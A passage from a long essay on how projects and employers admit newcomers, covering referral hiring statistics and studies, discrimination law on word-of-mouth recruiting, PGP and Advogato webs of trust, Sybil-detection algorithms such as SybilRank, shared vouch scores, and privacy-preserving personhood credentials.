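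AI may have had little to do with the decline in referral hiring. Direct applicants already made up more than half of hires at Ashby's customers in the first quarter of 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, and their share has hardly changed since. In 2021 employers were competing for scarce workers and had more reason to ask their staff for referrals. Ashby's mix of customers may also have changed. Still, hiring has not shifted back towards referrals during three years of increased applications.

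Some parts of the technology industry are different. For *State of the software engineering jobs market, 2025, part 2*, Orosz (2025) spoke to 30 hiring managers and 3 recruiters. Many of them said they hired few engineers from direct applications. One recruiter, who had hired more than 30 engineers that year, put the share at around 10%. But most of that recruiter's hires came from writing to promising people on LinkedIn (which recruiters call sourcing), not from referrals. Employ's figures for software and technology companies look similar, with 26.1% of hires sourced and 12% referred.

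Apart from referrals, employers may be relying more on people they already know. In *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks report*, Niderost (2025) writes that 46% of sourced hires by customers of Gem, another software company, were people already in the employer's records, such as earlier applicants who had narrowly missed a job. That figure comes from Gem's latest data and is up from 26% in 2021. In a survey of 529 employers by the job site iHire (2025), 42.3% had promoted or moved an employee instead of hiring from outside in the past year, up from 16.9% in the previous survey, and 30.8% had rehired former staff. These practices resemble known-contributor lists because they favor people with a history with the firm over people with a friend there.

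### A smaller share but a bigger advantage

Referred candidates can do better than ever while making up fewer of the hires. If a is referrals' share of applications and k is how many times as likely a referred applicant is to get the job as the average applicant, then

referrals' share of hires = a × k.

Suppose a firm fills ten jobs from 1,000 applications, 20 of them referred. It hires two of the referred applicants (10%) and eight of the others (0.8%). A few years later it fills ten jobs from 3,000 applications, again with 20 referred, and hires one referred applicant (5%) and nine others (0.3%). Referrals have fallen from 20% of hires to 10%, but referred applicants are now about 17 times as likely to be hired as the others, up from about 12 times.

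Westmark reports in *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?* that referrals fell from 2% of applications to Ashby's customers in early 2021 to less than 1% three years later. Direct applicants' chance of an offer dropped from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a steeper fall than for any other type of applicant. Of referred candidates, 40% got an interview, and 16% of those interviewed reached the offer stage.

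Each application from a stranger is therefore much less likely to lead to a job than it was, even though strangers as a group get more of the jobs. This fall overstates the change in each person's chances, because someone who sends three times as many applications, each with a third of the old chance, is about as likely as before to find work. People who still write a few careful applications lose the most.

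Referred candidates had a large advantage long before generative AI. Maurer (2016) reported in *Lever Study Shows 1 in 100 Candidates Is Hired* that employers using Lever's software hired 1 in 16 referred candidates and 1 in 152 direct applicants, a ratio of 9.5. Gem's ratio for 2021 to 2025 is 11. The companies define their categories differently, so the small difference between the ratios means little.

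In Greenhouse's figures, referrals make up 3.2% of applications and 11.6% of hires, so k is about 3.6. Outside job boards account for 49% of applications but only 22% of hires, while employers' own websites account for 23% of applications and 34% of hires. A referred applicant is thus about eight times as likely to be hired as someone from a job board, but only about two and a half times as likely as someone who applied through the employer's site. Finding that site takes some effort but no contacts. The site may simply attract more serious applicants, but in that case it still helps employers find them without asking whom they know.

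None of these ratios measures a referral's effect on a given person. Employees may refer better candidates, or tell candidates which jobs suit them, and these people would do well without a referral too. To separate these explanations, researchers need an experiment or data on how people perform once hired.

### Employers who think they rejected real people

In 2026, Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. About 90% said they had turned away real candidates because they mistook them for AI (Cawley, 2026, *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*). Among the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland, the figure was 89% (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*).

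This is an unusually direct admission of false exclusion, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A recruiter who wrongly rejected one person in a year counts the same as one who rejected hundreds, and few recruiters would have learned who the rejected people were. Greenhouse also sells automated interviews as a remedy. The suspicion behind the rejections has some basis, though. In a separate Employ survey of more than 1,200 recruiting professionals, 27% of organizations had confirmed at least some candidate fraud in 2026, up from 23% a year earlier (Fredriksen, 2026, *6 Recruiting Statistics You Need to Know Heading Into 2027*).

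Employers have most often responded to fake or AI-generated applications by interviewing people more, rather than by requiring applicants to have a contact at the company. In Britain and Ireland, 90% of employers had changed their hiring process because of such applications, and nearly half of those employers had added another interview with a person. An extra interview doesn't help candidates rejected on paper, and it takes staff time. Ashby's customers already spend about 23 hours interviewing for each technical hire, up from 18 in 2021.

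### What employers gain from referrals

Employers could benefit from referrals in three ways. The referrer may know something about the candidate that an application doesn't show. The candidate may work harder to avoid embarrassing the referrer. The candidate may also stay longer, perhaps because they knew what the job was like before starting or have a friend there.

Burks, Cowgill and colleagues' *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (2015) used personnel records from nine large firms: seven that ran call centers, a trucking company and a technology company. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their measured skills were similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents.

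The clearest difference was that referred workers quit less often. In trucking and call centers, where Burks and colleagues could calculate profit per worker, referred workers were substantially more profitable, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit. Retention matters to an employer who pays for several weeks of training before a new driver earns anything.

Brown, Setren and Topa (2016), in *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, followed candidates at one American corporation from application onward. Referred candidates were more likely to get the job, started on slightly higher pay and stayed longer. Their pay advantage faded with time, as one would expect if a referral gives the employer early information, because the employer eventually sees how good everyone is.

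Employers can't usually test that explanation, since they hire only the candidates they like. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, got around this problem by doing the hiring themselves. In three experiments on an online labor market, they hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired both referred and non-referred people to do the same tasks. The referred workers performed better and were more likely to finish the work, even when the researchers accounted for everything visible in their profiles, so the referrals contained information that the profiles didn't.

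Pallais and Sands found no sign that referred workers tried harder for the referrer's sake. In one experiment, they varied whether workers had reason to think a poor performance would reflect on their referrer, and this made no clear difference. Referred workers did especially well when they worked in a team with their referrer, though perhaps more because they communicated easily than out of loyalty.

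Effort seems to matter more where employers can punish the referrer. In *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals?*, Heath (2018) found that pay patterns among garment workers in Bangladesh fit this explanation better than the idea that referrers pick out good workers. If a new worker performs badly, the factory can hold down the referrer's wages, which gives the referrer a reason to make sure the newcomer works hard. An online employer who hires somebody for a few hours can't punish a referrer this way.

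*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in a European grocery chain. Some stores introduced a referral program, with bonuses of different sizes, and others did not. Bigger bonuses brought in more referrals, though still a modest number, and those referrals were of lower quality. Overall, the program still cut staff departures by 15% and labor costs by up to 3%.

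Few of those savings came from the referred workers. Most came from other workers in the same stores, who also stayed longer. Friebel and colleagues think they most likely stayed because they valued having a say in hiring. If so, a firm could get much of the benefit by involving staff in another way, such as on interview panels, without giving their friends an advantage.

### Who gets left out

Referrals can benefit an employer even while shutting out good candidates. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) showed this in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, using a real recruitment drive for survey interviewers in Malawi. They tested applicants for the job, then offered each a fee to refer one other person. They randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either sex. The fee was fixed for some applicants and, for others, depended on how well the referred person did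 on the test.

Women made up nearly two in five ordinary applicants, but only about a quarter of the people men referred when they could choose freely. In the vouching model, this corresponds to an h of roughly 0.35, slightly higher than at the three firms in Rubineau and Fernandez's review. Men who had to refer a woman could find qualified ones, so they did not lack suitable female contacts. Paying for performance did not change whom men chose. Women referred more women than men did, but too few of those women qualified to make up for the men's choices.

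The experiment is unusual in showing that the missing candidates existed and were good enough. It also suggests that employers could find them simply by asking. An employer that invites each employee to suggest one man and one woman would lose little quality in the men's referrals, at least if its staff resemble the applicants in Malawi.

Race gaps can arise at several stages, and studies disagree about which ones matter. In *Offering a Job*, Petersen, Saporta and Seidel (2000) examined all 35,229 people who applied to a medium-sized American technology company between 1985 and 1994. Age and education explained all the hiring differences between men and women. Ethnic minorities did worse than white applicants with similar qualifications, but the gap disappeared once Petersen and colleagues accounted for how people came to apply. Minority applicants were less likely to come through a personal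 contact, the route with the best chance of success. As in the vouching model, an audit of the managers' decisions would find no bias, because the disadvantage arose before anybody applied.

In *Networks, Race, and Hiring*, Fernandez and Fernandez-Mateo (2006) warn against assuming that referrals shut minorities out everywhere. They traced the chain of contacts leading to desirable jobs at a factory and checked each link where minorities might be cut off: few might work there, those who did might refer less often or refer fewer people of their own race, or managers might give their referrals less weight. Contacts affected several stages, but they found little evidence that contacts cut minorities off from jobs at this employer. A group that already has members among the employees can use referrals as well as any other group, much as the vouching model predicts when a group's share of insiders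 is close to its share of outsiders.

Employees at the American corporation that Brown, Setren and Topa studied often referred people like themselves. According to a 2013 *New York Times* article on an early version of the study, 63.5% of employees who made a referral recommended someone of their own sex, and 71.5% recommended someone of their own race or ethnicity. If half the possible candidates were women, the first figure would mean an h of about 0.27. We would need to know the racial makeup of the pool to convert the second figure in the same way.

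The kind of contact also matters. Lester, Rivers and Topa (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, used an American household survey to compare referrals from business contacts, such as former colleagues, with those from friends and family. Business referrals were more common in skilled occupations and tended to lead to better pay. Friends and relatives more often helped people into less skilled work, without the same gain in pay. Among people who found a job through someone they knew, those who already had good careers therefore probably benefited more. Newcomers have no former colleagues yet, so they are less likely to get the more valuable business referrals.

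### When a referral helps someone with weak credentials

Referrals can also help people whom formal hiring would overlook. Hensvik and Skans (2016), in *Social Networks, Employee Selection, and Labor Market Outcomes*, measured ability using scores from the military service tests that nearly all young men in Sweden once took. Employers did not normally see these scores. New hires who had previously worked with a current employee had higher scores but less schooling than other new hires, evidently because the former colleague knew of ability that their schooling did not show.

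Dustmann, Glitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large German city (*Referral-Based Job Search Networks*, 2016). Workers hired through referrals earned more and were less likely to leave, and both differences shrank the longer they stayed. At the corporation Brown, Setren and Topa studied, too, referrals had the strongest effects in less skilled jobs, where an employer may learn little from a résumé.

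These findings are compatible with those from Malawi. In Sweden the contact had worked alongside the candidate, which is a good way to learn whether somebody is capable. In Malawi people could name anyone they knew, and men mostly named men even when money was at stake. Referrals are most likely to help undervalued people when insiders have seen them work, and most likely to exclude people when insiders choose from their general acquaintance and differ from the outsiders who want to get in. Both can happen at one firm, which might hire a talented mechanic without a certificate who once worked with the foreman and pass over an equally talented one who didn't.

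Ashby's records support this distinction. *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks* (Westmark, 2026) reports that, for business jobs, employers interviewed 37% of candidates referred by employees who did the same kind of work and 26% of those referred by other employees. They hired 5.2% and 3.1%, respectively. An accountant's opinion of another accountant seems to be more informative than a programmer's, although employers may also just trust it more.

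### The law on word-of-mouth hiring

Under American law, a hiring practice that excludes a group can be illegal even if nobody intended the exclusion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court read it to cover practices that look neutral but have a disparate impact, meaning they fall much more heavily on a group defined by one of these traits. Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

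A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less harm. When the practice is hiring through referrals, an obvious and cheap alternative is often to advertise the job as well.

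Workers have won such cases when employers recruited through a nearly all-white workforce. In *Parham v. Southwestern Bell* (1970), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company's reliance on its employees' referrals helped keep Black applicants out. In *Thomas v. Washington County School Board* (1990), another appeals court found that a Virginia school board broke the law by hiring employees' relatives and advertising vacancies only inside its own schools, where almost everyone who would see the notices was white.

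The appeals court in Chicago has been much more sympathetic to employers. *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991) concerned a factory where about 6% of new entry-level workers were Black, in a city where Black people were over a third of the workers available for such jobs. Employees told their friends about openings, and the company waited for people to apply. The court ruled that this waiting was not an employer practice, so the case failed at the first step.

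Two years later, in *EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems*, the same court ruled for a small cleaning company with a Korean owner. Koreans made up less than 1% of the area's workforce but 81% of the company's new hires. Judge Richard Posner wrote that word of mouth was the cheapest way for such a company to recruit, and that choosing it for that reason was not evidence of intentional discrimination. A strict rule against word-of-mouth hiring would burden the many immigrant businesses that use it, along with the firms that have long excluded immigrants.

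Under the Chicago court's reasoning, an employer that only accepts its employees' friends is safer than one that organizes referrals. A company that pays referral bonuses or reads referred applications first has clearly adopted a practice. AI-written applications might help it at the second step, because it could argue that it has no affordable way to judge thousands of strangers. But the worker could answer that most employers still make most of their hires from direct applications.

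The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, and some states have similar laws. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how many recruits had friends at the firm, and without a commission investigation has to pay a lawyer before finding out.

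Britain has a comparable rule against indirect discrimination in the Equality Act 2010. A practice that puts people of one sex or race at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In its official guidance, the Equality and Human Rights Commission warns that recruiting through existing staff can keep other racial groups out, and recommends advertising widely.

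In the British case *Coker v Lord Chancellor* (2001), decided under earlier legislation, Jane Coker and Martha Osamor challenged the appointment of a special adviser. The Lord Chancellor, a senior government minister, had chosen the adviser from among people he already knew, without advertising. Coker and Osamor argued that this disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the minister's circle was so small that it excluded almost everybody, men and women alike. By that logic, oddly, hiring from a very small circle can be easier to defend than hiring from a group of several hundred people, most of them men.

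### From paid employees to unpaid contributors

Most of the profit from referrals in trucking and call centers came from lower turnover and cheaper recruitment. Open source projects and research archives can expect some of the benefits employers get from referrals, but generally not the savings from lower turnover. A project that needs a single bug fixed loses no wages or training if the contributor then disappears, so retention matters mainly when the project is looking for future maintainers.

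Referrals should also be informative in open source and on arXiv, provided that the insider has seen the person's work. Seeing that work may be easier in open source than in hiring, because a maintainer can read the code that a newcomer wrote for another project. But a maintainer who approves a stranger after one short request, or an arXiv endorser who has only glanced at a paper, knows far less about the person than the former colleagues in Sweden did.

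An employee who refers someone also has more to lose than an open source maintainer who vouches for a contributor. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid people in Kolkata to refer others for short-term work. Those who received a fixed fee were more likely to name relatives. When the fee depended on the other person's performance, people named more coworkers, and the most able participants chose better candidates. A maintainer gets no fee and risks at most some embarrassment, so friendship may count for more. But the lack of payment also spares projects the weak referrals that larger bonuses attracted at the grocery chain.

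The findings about exclusion probably carry over better than those about quality, because they depend less on pay. Men in Malawi referred few women under either kind of fee, and the gap at the technology company that Petersen and colleagues studied came from who had contacts before applying.

The hiring studies may understate the harm of vouching at projects that close every unvouched pull request. Every employer in those studies also considered people without referrals, and direct applicants still get more than half the jobs at Ashby's and Employ's customers. These projects offer no such alternative unless, like Ghostty, they let strangers ask for a vouch. The people they shut out usually couldn't rely on employment law either, because Title VII generally doesn't protect unpaid volunteers.

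## Web-of-trust systems and people at the edge of the network

Most of the vouches described so far admit a person to a single project, archive or employer. In a web of trust, members certify one another, and they or their software use these links to decide whom to trust. If Ana trusts Ben and Ben has certified Chen, Ana can accept Chen without meeting him. A newcomer would then need one good contact somewhere in the network instead of one at every project. How much this helps depends on how many links a chain of trust can have and on how well the newcomer's contacts are connected to everyone else.

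### PGP and the signing of keys

The best-known web of trust developed around PGP, an encryption program from 1991. Each user publishes a key, which other people need to send them secret messages and check their signatures. Anyone can publish a key under somebody else's name, so users sign one another's keys to confirm whose they are. Ben might meet Chen, look at his passport and sign his key. If Ana has already checked Ben's key and believes he is careful, she can rely on his signature on Chen's key.

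Longer chains work the same way. By default, GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP keys, accepts a stranger's key if the user fully trusts everyone along one chain or if at least three separate chains lead to it. No chain may be longer than five keys. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) explains that this makes the system hard to fool. An attacker can create a thousand false identities that sign one another's keys, but they don't affect Ana unless she has chosen to trust one of them. The drawback is that Ana has to judge for herself how carefully each person in a chain checks identities.

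People collected many of their signatures at keysigning parties, often held at conferences. A programmer who goes to conferences might collect twenty signatures in an evening, while an equally careful programmer in a town with no other PGP users would have to travel to get one. Ulrich and colleagues found signs of this when they used software to divide the network's core into closely connected groups. With one of the methods they tried, 38% of the groups had at least 80% of their keys registered to email addresses from a single country. In about 40% of the groups, the signatures were made within a month of one another, as one would expect after a party. Another method found far fewer groups with signatures so close in date.

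Ulrich and colleagues also measured how much of the network was mutually reachable, meaning that a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. In December 2009 the public key servers held about 2.7 million keys, half a million of them expired or revoked. Only 325,410 valid keys had given or received a valid signature. The largest mutually reachable group contained about 45,000 keys, or 14% of the keys with signatures and less than 2% of all published keys. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) puts the group at about 40,000 keys.

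Many of the other owners may never have wanted to join, since two friends can check each other's keys without a web of trust. But some had tried to join. About 18,000 keys outside the core had a signature chain leading into it but none leading back, so their owners could verify members of the core, but no member could verify them. Even inside the core, three-quarters of keys could reach no more than about 30,500 others within GnuPG's limit of five steps.

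Ulrich and colleagues advise newcomers to get a signature from someone in the core as early as possible, or from an organization that signs keys for the public. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, which gave people without contacts a way to get a signature. But only 2,578 of those keys were in the core, because a key's owner also has to sign other keys for it to join.

PGP's web of trust declined partly because signing keys by hand takes time, and partly because the network is useful only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, which many people would prefer to keep private. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* gives these as the two main problems at the Linux kernel, where every developer's key still needs signatures from two other kernel developers. In 2019, vandals attached huge numbers of junk signatures to some well-known users' keys,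 and GnuPG's developers responded by making it ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default. Many old signatures have also lost their value because they use SHA-1, which GnuPG no longer treats as secure, according to Kleine-König's *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*. Kernel developers who relied on those signatures may have to meet and sign again, which is hardest for those who live far from the others.

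### How Advogato computed trust

Each PGP user decides whom to trust, but Advogato, a message board for free software developers that Raph Levien launched in November 1999, computed one answer for everybody. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and only people the software accepted could post articles and comments. The method developed from one that *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) had proposed for checking keys.

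Trust on Advogato flowed outward from a few chosen accounts, called seeds. C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* lists them as raph, miguel, federico and alan. Each member could receive a limited amount of trust, called their capacity, which shrank with distance from the seeds. An accepted member used up one unit and could pass the rest to people they had certified. In an example from Levien's *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), a member with a capacity of 9 can pass on 8 units, and one with a capacity of 3 can pass on 2. A maximum-flow algorithm then routed trust within these limits to admit as many people as possible.

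This limits the damage from a mistaken certification. Suppose an attacker fools some honest members into certifying fake accounts. All the trust that reaches the fakes has to pass through those members, so

fakes accepted ≤ sum of (c − 1) over the fooled members,

where c is a member's capacity. If the only fooled member has a capacity of 3, at most two fakes get in, even if the attacker creates a thousand.

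The same capacity limits also keep out honest people at the edge of the network. A member with a capacity of 1 has nothing left to pass on, so a newcomer who knows only such members can't get in, even if twenty of them vouch. Certifying well-known members doesn't help the newcomer either, because trust flows only from the certifier to the person certified.

Levien reports very little spam or trolling on a site with more than 1,000 active members and calls this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked, but he doesn't estimate how many deserving people it left out. He also concedes that hard-coding the seeds in the software was a concern, though it had caused no trouble in practice. Squarefree's *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* argues that the limit on fakes can fail. If attackers can also influence which other members the fooled members certify, they can raise those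 members' capacities, and the trust they gain grows with the square of their effort. A commenter replied that Levien's proof holds if attackers can only persuade members to certify fakes.

### Finding fakes with random walks

Later researchers tried to detect Sybil attacks on social networks with millions of users. Their methods start from an account known to be honest and rely on two assumptions. The first is that honest people are well connected to one another, so a short random walk (repeatedly moving from an account to one of its contacts at random) can end up almost anywhere among them. The second is that fake accounts can link to one another freely but have few links to honest people, so a walk that starts from an honest account rarely reaches a fake one.

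SybilGuard, published in 2006, compares a walk from the trusted account with a walk from a suspect account and accepts the suspect if the two cross. SybilLimit, from 2008, uses many shorter walks from each account and checks whether any walk from one ends on the same link as a walk from the other. It also limits how many suspects it accepts through each final link, so that a few links to honest people can't let in an unlimited number of fakes.

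SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed for large networks, calculates where such walks would end instead of sampling them. It divides a fixed amount of trust among several seeds. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its contacts and receives shares from them:

new trust of v = sum, over v's contacts u, of (trust of u ÷ number of u's contacts).

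SybilRank stops after a small number of steps, before trust has spread evenly. It then divides each account's trust by its number of contacts and ranks accounts by the result. Without this division, popular accounts would score well simply because more links lead to them.

### Five honest people who look like fakes

A small invented network shows how this affects outsiders. Its ten insiders all know one another, as do its five honest outsiders, and one outsider also knows one insider. Each insider starts with a tenth of a unit of trust, and the outsiders start with none.

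At the first step, the insider with the outside contact splits 0.1 among ten people, so 0.01 crosses to the outsiders. More crosses at each later step, while a little flows back. The outsiders hold 1% of all the trust after one step, 1.8% after two, 2.6% after three and 3.4% after four.

We score each group by dividing its trust by its number of link ends, counting each link once for each person it joins. The insiders have 91 link ends (9 for each of ten people, plus 1 for the outside link), and the outsiders have 21 (4 for each of five people, plus 1). The insiders' score is 0.966 ÷ 91, or about 0.0106, and the outsiders' is 0.034 ÷ 21, or about 0.0016, which is about 15% of the insiders' score. The outsider with the inside contact scores about 25% as high as the insiders, and the other four score about 12% as high.

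SybilRank stops circulating trust early because otherwise every account, including the fakes, would eventually have the same score. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the five outsiders are real people, so five fake accounts with the same links would get exactly the same scores.

The outsiders' position changes quickly with a few more links or a seed of their own.

| Network | Outsiders' share of trust | Outsiders' score compared with insiders' |
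|---|---|---|
| One link between the groups | 3.4% | 15% |
| Three links, between different pairs | 9.2% | 41% |
| Five links, between different pairs | 13.8% | 61% |
| One link, and one of the other four outsiders as an eleventh seed | 11.1% | 54% |

Placing one seed among the outsiders helps them more than two extra links. Nobody has to make a new acquaintance; whoever runs the system only has to check one outsider and start some of the trust there. Extra links help fake accounts as much as honest people. An attacker who tricks three insiders into linking to five fake accounts gets a score of 41%, well above what honest outsiders get with one genuine link.

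### The same problem in real networks

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that this weakness is general. It compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods, SybilInfer and SumUp, on an artificial network with two communities of 256 accounts each. All four ranked roughly the same 256 accounts highest, those in the trusted account's community, but hardly agreed on the order within each community. In effect, they were detecting the community around the trusted account rather than distinguishing honest people from fakes.

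Viswanath and colleagues attached 256 fake accounts to a network of 512 honest ones. They then rearranged the honest accounts' links, without changing anyone's number of contacts, until the honest accounts formed two communities joined by only five links. The methods ranked most honest accounts above the fakes when the honest accounts formed one well-mixed group, but the rankings were little better than chance when they formed two communities.

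Across eight real networks, the methods also did worse the more a network was divided into separate communities, with a correlation of −0.81. The network of Advogato's developers was one of the less divided, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no more clustering than in a random network. Three co-authorship networks of physicists scored between 0.62 and 0.79. A research archive that computed trust from co-authorship would therefore risk mistaking a small specialty for a group of fakes.

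Attackers can do more damage by choosing their links carefully. When Viswanath and colleagues let fake accounts link to accounts near the trusted one in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the methods tended to rank the fakes above real students. An honest newcomer is unlikely to plan friendships this way, so a determined attacker may do better.

Newcomers can have trouble even if they belong to the right community. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020), a study of Facebook accounts, points out that new fake accounts are hard to detect from their connections because new real accounts have few connections too.

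SybilRank deals with separate communities by placing seeds in each. At Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, Cao and colleagues used software to find the main communities and had people inspect about 100 accounts so that only real users became seeds. They reported that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's 14 reviewers had been inspecting after user complaints.

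But if Tuenti had automatically suspended all 200,000 accounts, roughly 20,000 of the suspensions would have been wrong. Cao and colleagues recommend using the ranking to decide which accounts people should inspect first, because no method they knew of was accurate enough to suspend accounts on its own. A project could likewise use a trust score to decide which submissions need a closer look. That would still take reviewers' time, but less than reading everything with equal care.

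Viswanath and colleagues suggest limiting what extra accounts can gain instead of trying to identify them. SumUp, for example, limits how many votes can come from a suspicious part of a network. The researchers also note that people can have good reasons for keeping several accounts, such as separating work from family.

### Scores that follow people across projects

Several recent proposals would let trust earned at one project count at another. LF Decentralized Trust, part of the Linux Foundation, is developing a replacement for the kernel's web of trust. Two developers who know each other exchange digital credentials that confirm the relationship. Unlike PGP users, they don't have to make that relationship public. A project can also issue membership credentials, which a kernel developer could show to another project instead of starting again as a stranger. The system also uses personhood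 credentials.

This makes certification faster, but people still have to meet someone. LF Decentralized Trust tested the idea at a one-day event in 2026, where about 200 people used an app to form more than 650 connections. The app saved them the slow work of signing keys, but people who couldn't attend formed none of these connections.

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would score how well a contributor handles security. The score would draw on seven kinds of evidence, including vulnerabilities in the person's earlier code and how quickly they fixed them. The system would adjust it for how long the person has contributed and how well connected they are to other developers. It would advise maintainers on how closely to review a contribution, but would not reject any.

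Kalu and colleagues want the system to treat missing evidence as unknown, not as a bad sign, and to recommend extra checks for people with short histories. This protects newcomers from automatic refusal, but the adjustments for experience and connections would still lower their scores, and a busy maintainer might read only submissions from people with high scores. Kalu and colleagues also expect some people to contribute less if they know a system is scoring them. To limit this, they would use the scores only at important, security-sensitive projects, show them only to maintainers whose projects the person wants to join, and ask contributors for consent. They have not yet tested whether the scores predict anything.

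A simpler version appeared within weeks of Vouch's release. *Show HN*, by rosslazer, describes a website that collects the public lists of every project using Vouch and gives each person a combined score. Vouches from projects with more GitHub stars count for more, so a newcomer who had done good work for a small project would get less credit than someone who had done the same work for a famous one. The planned next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically from these scores. This would save maintainers work, but it would also spread one maintainer's careless vouch to projects whose maintainers had never looked at the person.

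Denunciations could spread too. Suppose that a newcomer contributes to ten projects and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly denouncing an honest person. If the projects keep separate lists, the newcomer loses access to 0.1 projects on average. If a denunciation by one project counts at all ten, the chance of losing access everywhere is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%,

and the average loss is 0.96 projects, almost ten times as many. Sharing denunciations also spares nine projects from dealing with a spammer whom the tenth has already identified. But a spammer can abandon a denounced account at little cost, whereas an honest programmer may have years of work and a professional reputation attached to theirs.

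Projects could reduce this harm by treating another project's denunciation as a reason to look more closely, not as a ban. They could also record why the person was denounced, let them appeal and remove old entries. All of these take maintainers' time, which a shared list is supposed to save.

### What a vouch does not certify

A signature on a PGP key confirms only that the key belongs to the person it names. The signer may know nothing about that person's honesty or skill. A high SybilRank score suggests that an account belongs to a real person, and a Vouch entry means that someone at the project was willing to let a person submit code. A project that accepts certificates from elsewhere can easily read more into them than the voucher meant. A maintainer who approved somebody to correct spelling mistakes may not have wanted another project to trust that person with security code.

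None of these certificates predicts how a person will behave later. The backdoor in xz came from a contributor who had spent years earning the project's trust. Kalu and colleagues accept that no reputation system works against someone who builds trust in order to abuse it, though this takes the attacker a lot of time. They find warning signs in that contributor's early record, including a recent account and little public work. Most honest newcomers show the same signs, so a rule strict enough to stop such an attacker at the start would also stop many honest newcomers.

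A vouch also can't show who is using an account now. In 2018, attackers obtained the login of a maintainer of ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code, and published malicious updates under the maintainer's name. A reputation system would have given those updates the maintainer's good score. Two-factor authentication, which doesn't depend on whom the maintainer knows, could have made the theft much harder.

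## Personhood credentials and the people who cannot get one

Personhood credentials, like two-factor authentication, work no matter whom their owner knows. But to get one, a newcomer first has to find an issuer, an institution that will check that they are a real, distinct person and give them the credential.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for a personhood credential system. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The person can use it under a different pseudonym at each website, and nobody can link the pseudonyms to one another or to the person, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

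### From enrolment to pseudonym

Suppose a programmer named Dina applies for a credential. The issuer checks, perhaps from her passport, that she is a real person and has not already received one. Her phone creates a secret key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid credentials. The issuer can record that the passport number has been used without recording which key went with it. If Dina applies again, the issuer will refuse her, but it can't follow what she does with the first credential.

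Dina then opens an account on a website. Her phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the issuer's list. The website can check the proof but can't tell which key is hers. If the phone sent her public key instead, other websites could recognize the same key and share their records about her.

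The website also needs to know whether Dina already has an account. Her phone therefore computes

pseudonym = H(secret key, name of the website),

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and website always give the same pseudonym, so the website would notice if Dina tried to open a second account. At another website she gets an unrelated pseudonym, so the two can't tell that they have the same user. Cryptographers call this value a nullifier. Similar values in digital cash stop people from spending a coin twice.

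A website that bans Dina's pseudonym keeps her out without learning who she is, and she can't come back with a new account the way curl's banned reporters did. The ban also can't spread to other websites, as a shared denunciation could. But if the ban was a mistake, she can no longer quietly start again under another name. Adler and colleagues recognize this risk and want websites to make their rules clear in advance.

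People lose phones and sell accounts, so Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or holders to verify themselves again periodically. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which key can't tell which one to cancel when somebody reports a lost phone. Short expiry periods limit the damage, but every holder must then return to the issuer more often, which is hardest on those who live far from one.

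### What a limit per person can do

A credential is most useful where the number of people matters. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The commission could have filtered out most of them by requiring a credential from each commenter. In open source, a credential would stop people from using extra accounts to get around a cap on pull requests. Software can check the credentials, so this would take maintainers almost no time.

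Some floods come from many people who each send a little, like most of those whose work is in Raskin and colleagues' collection of AI slop. A limit of one account per person would not have stopped these floods.

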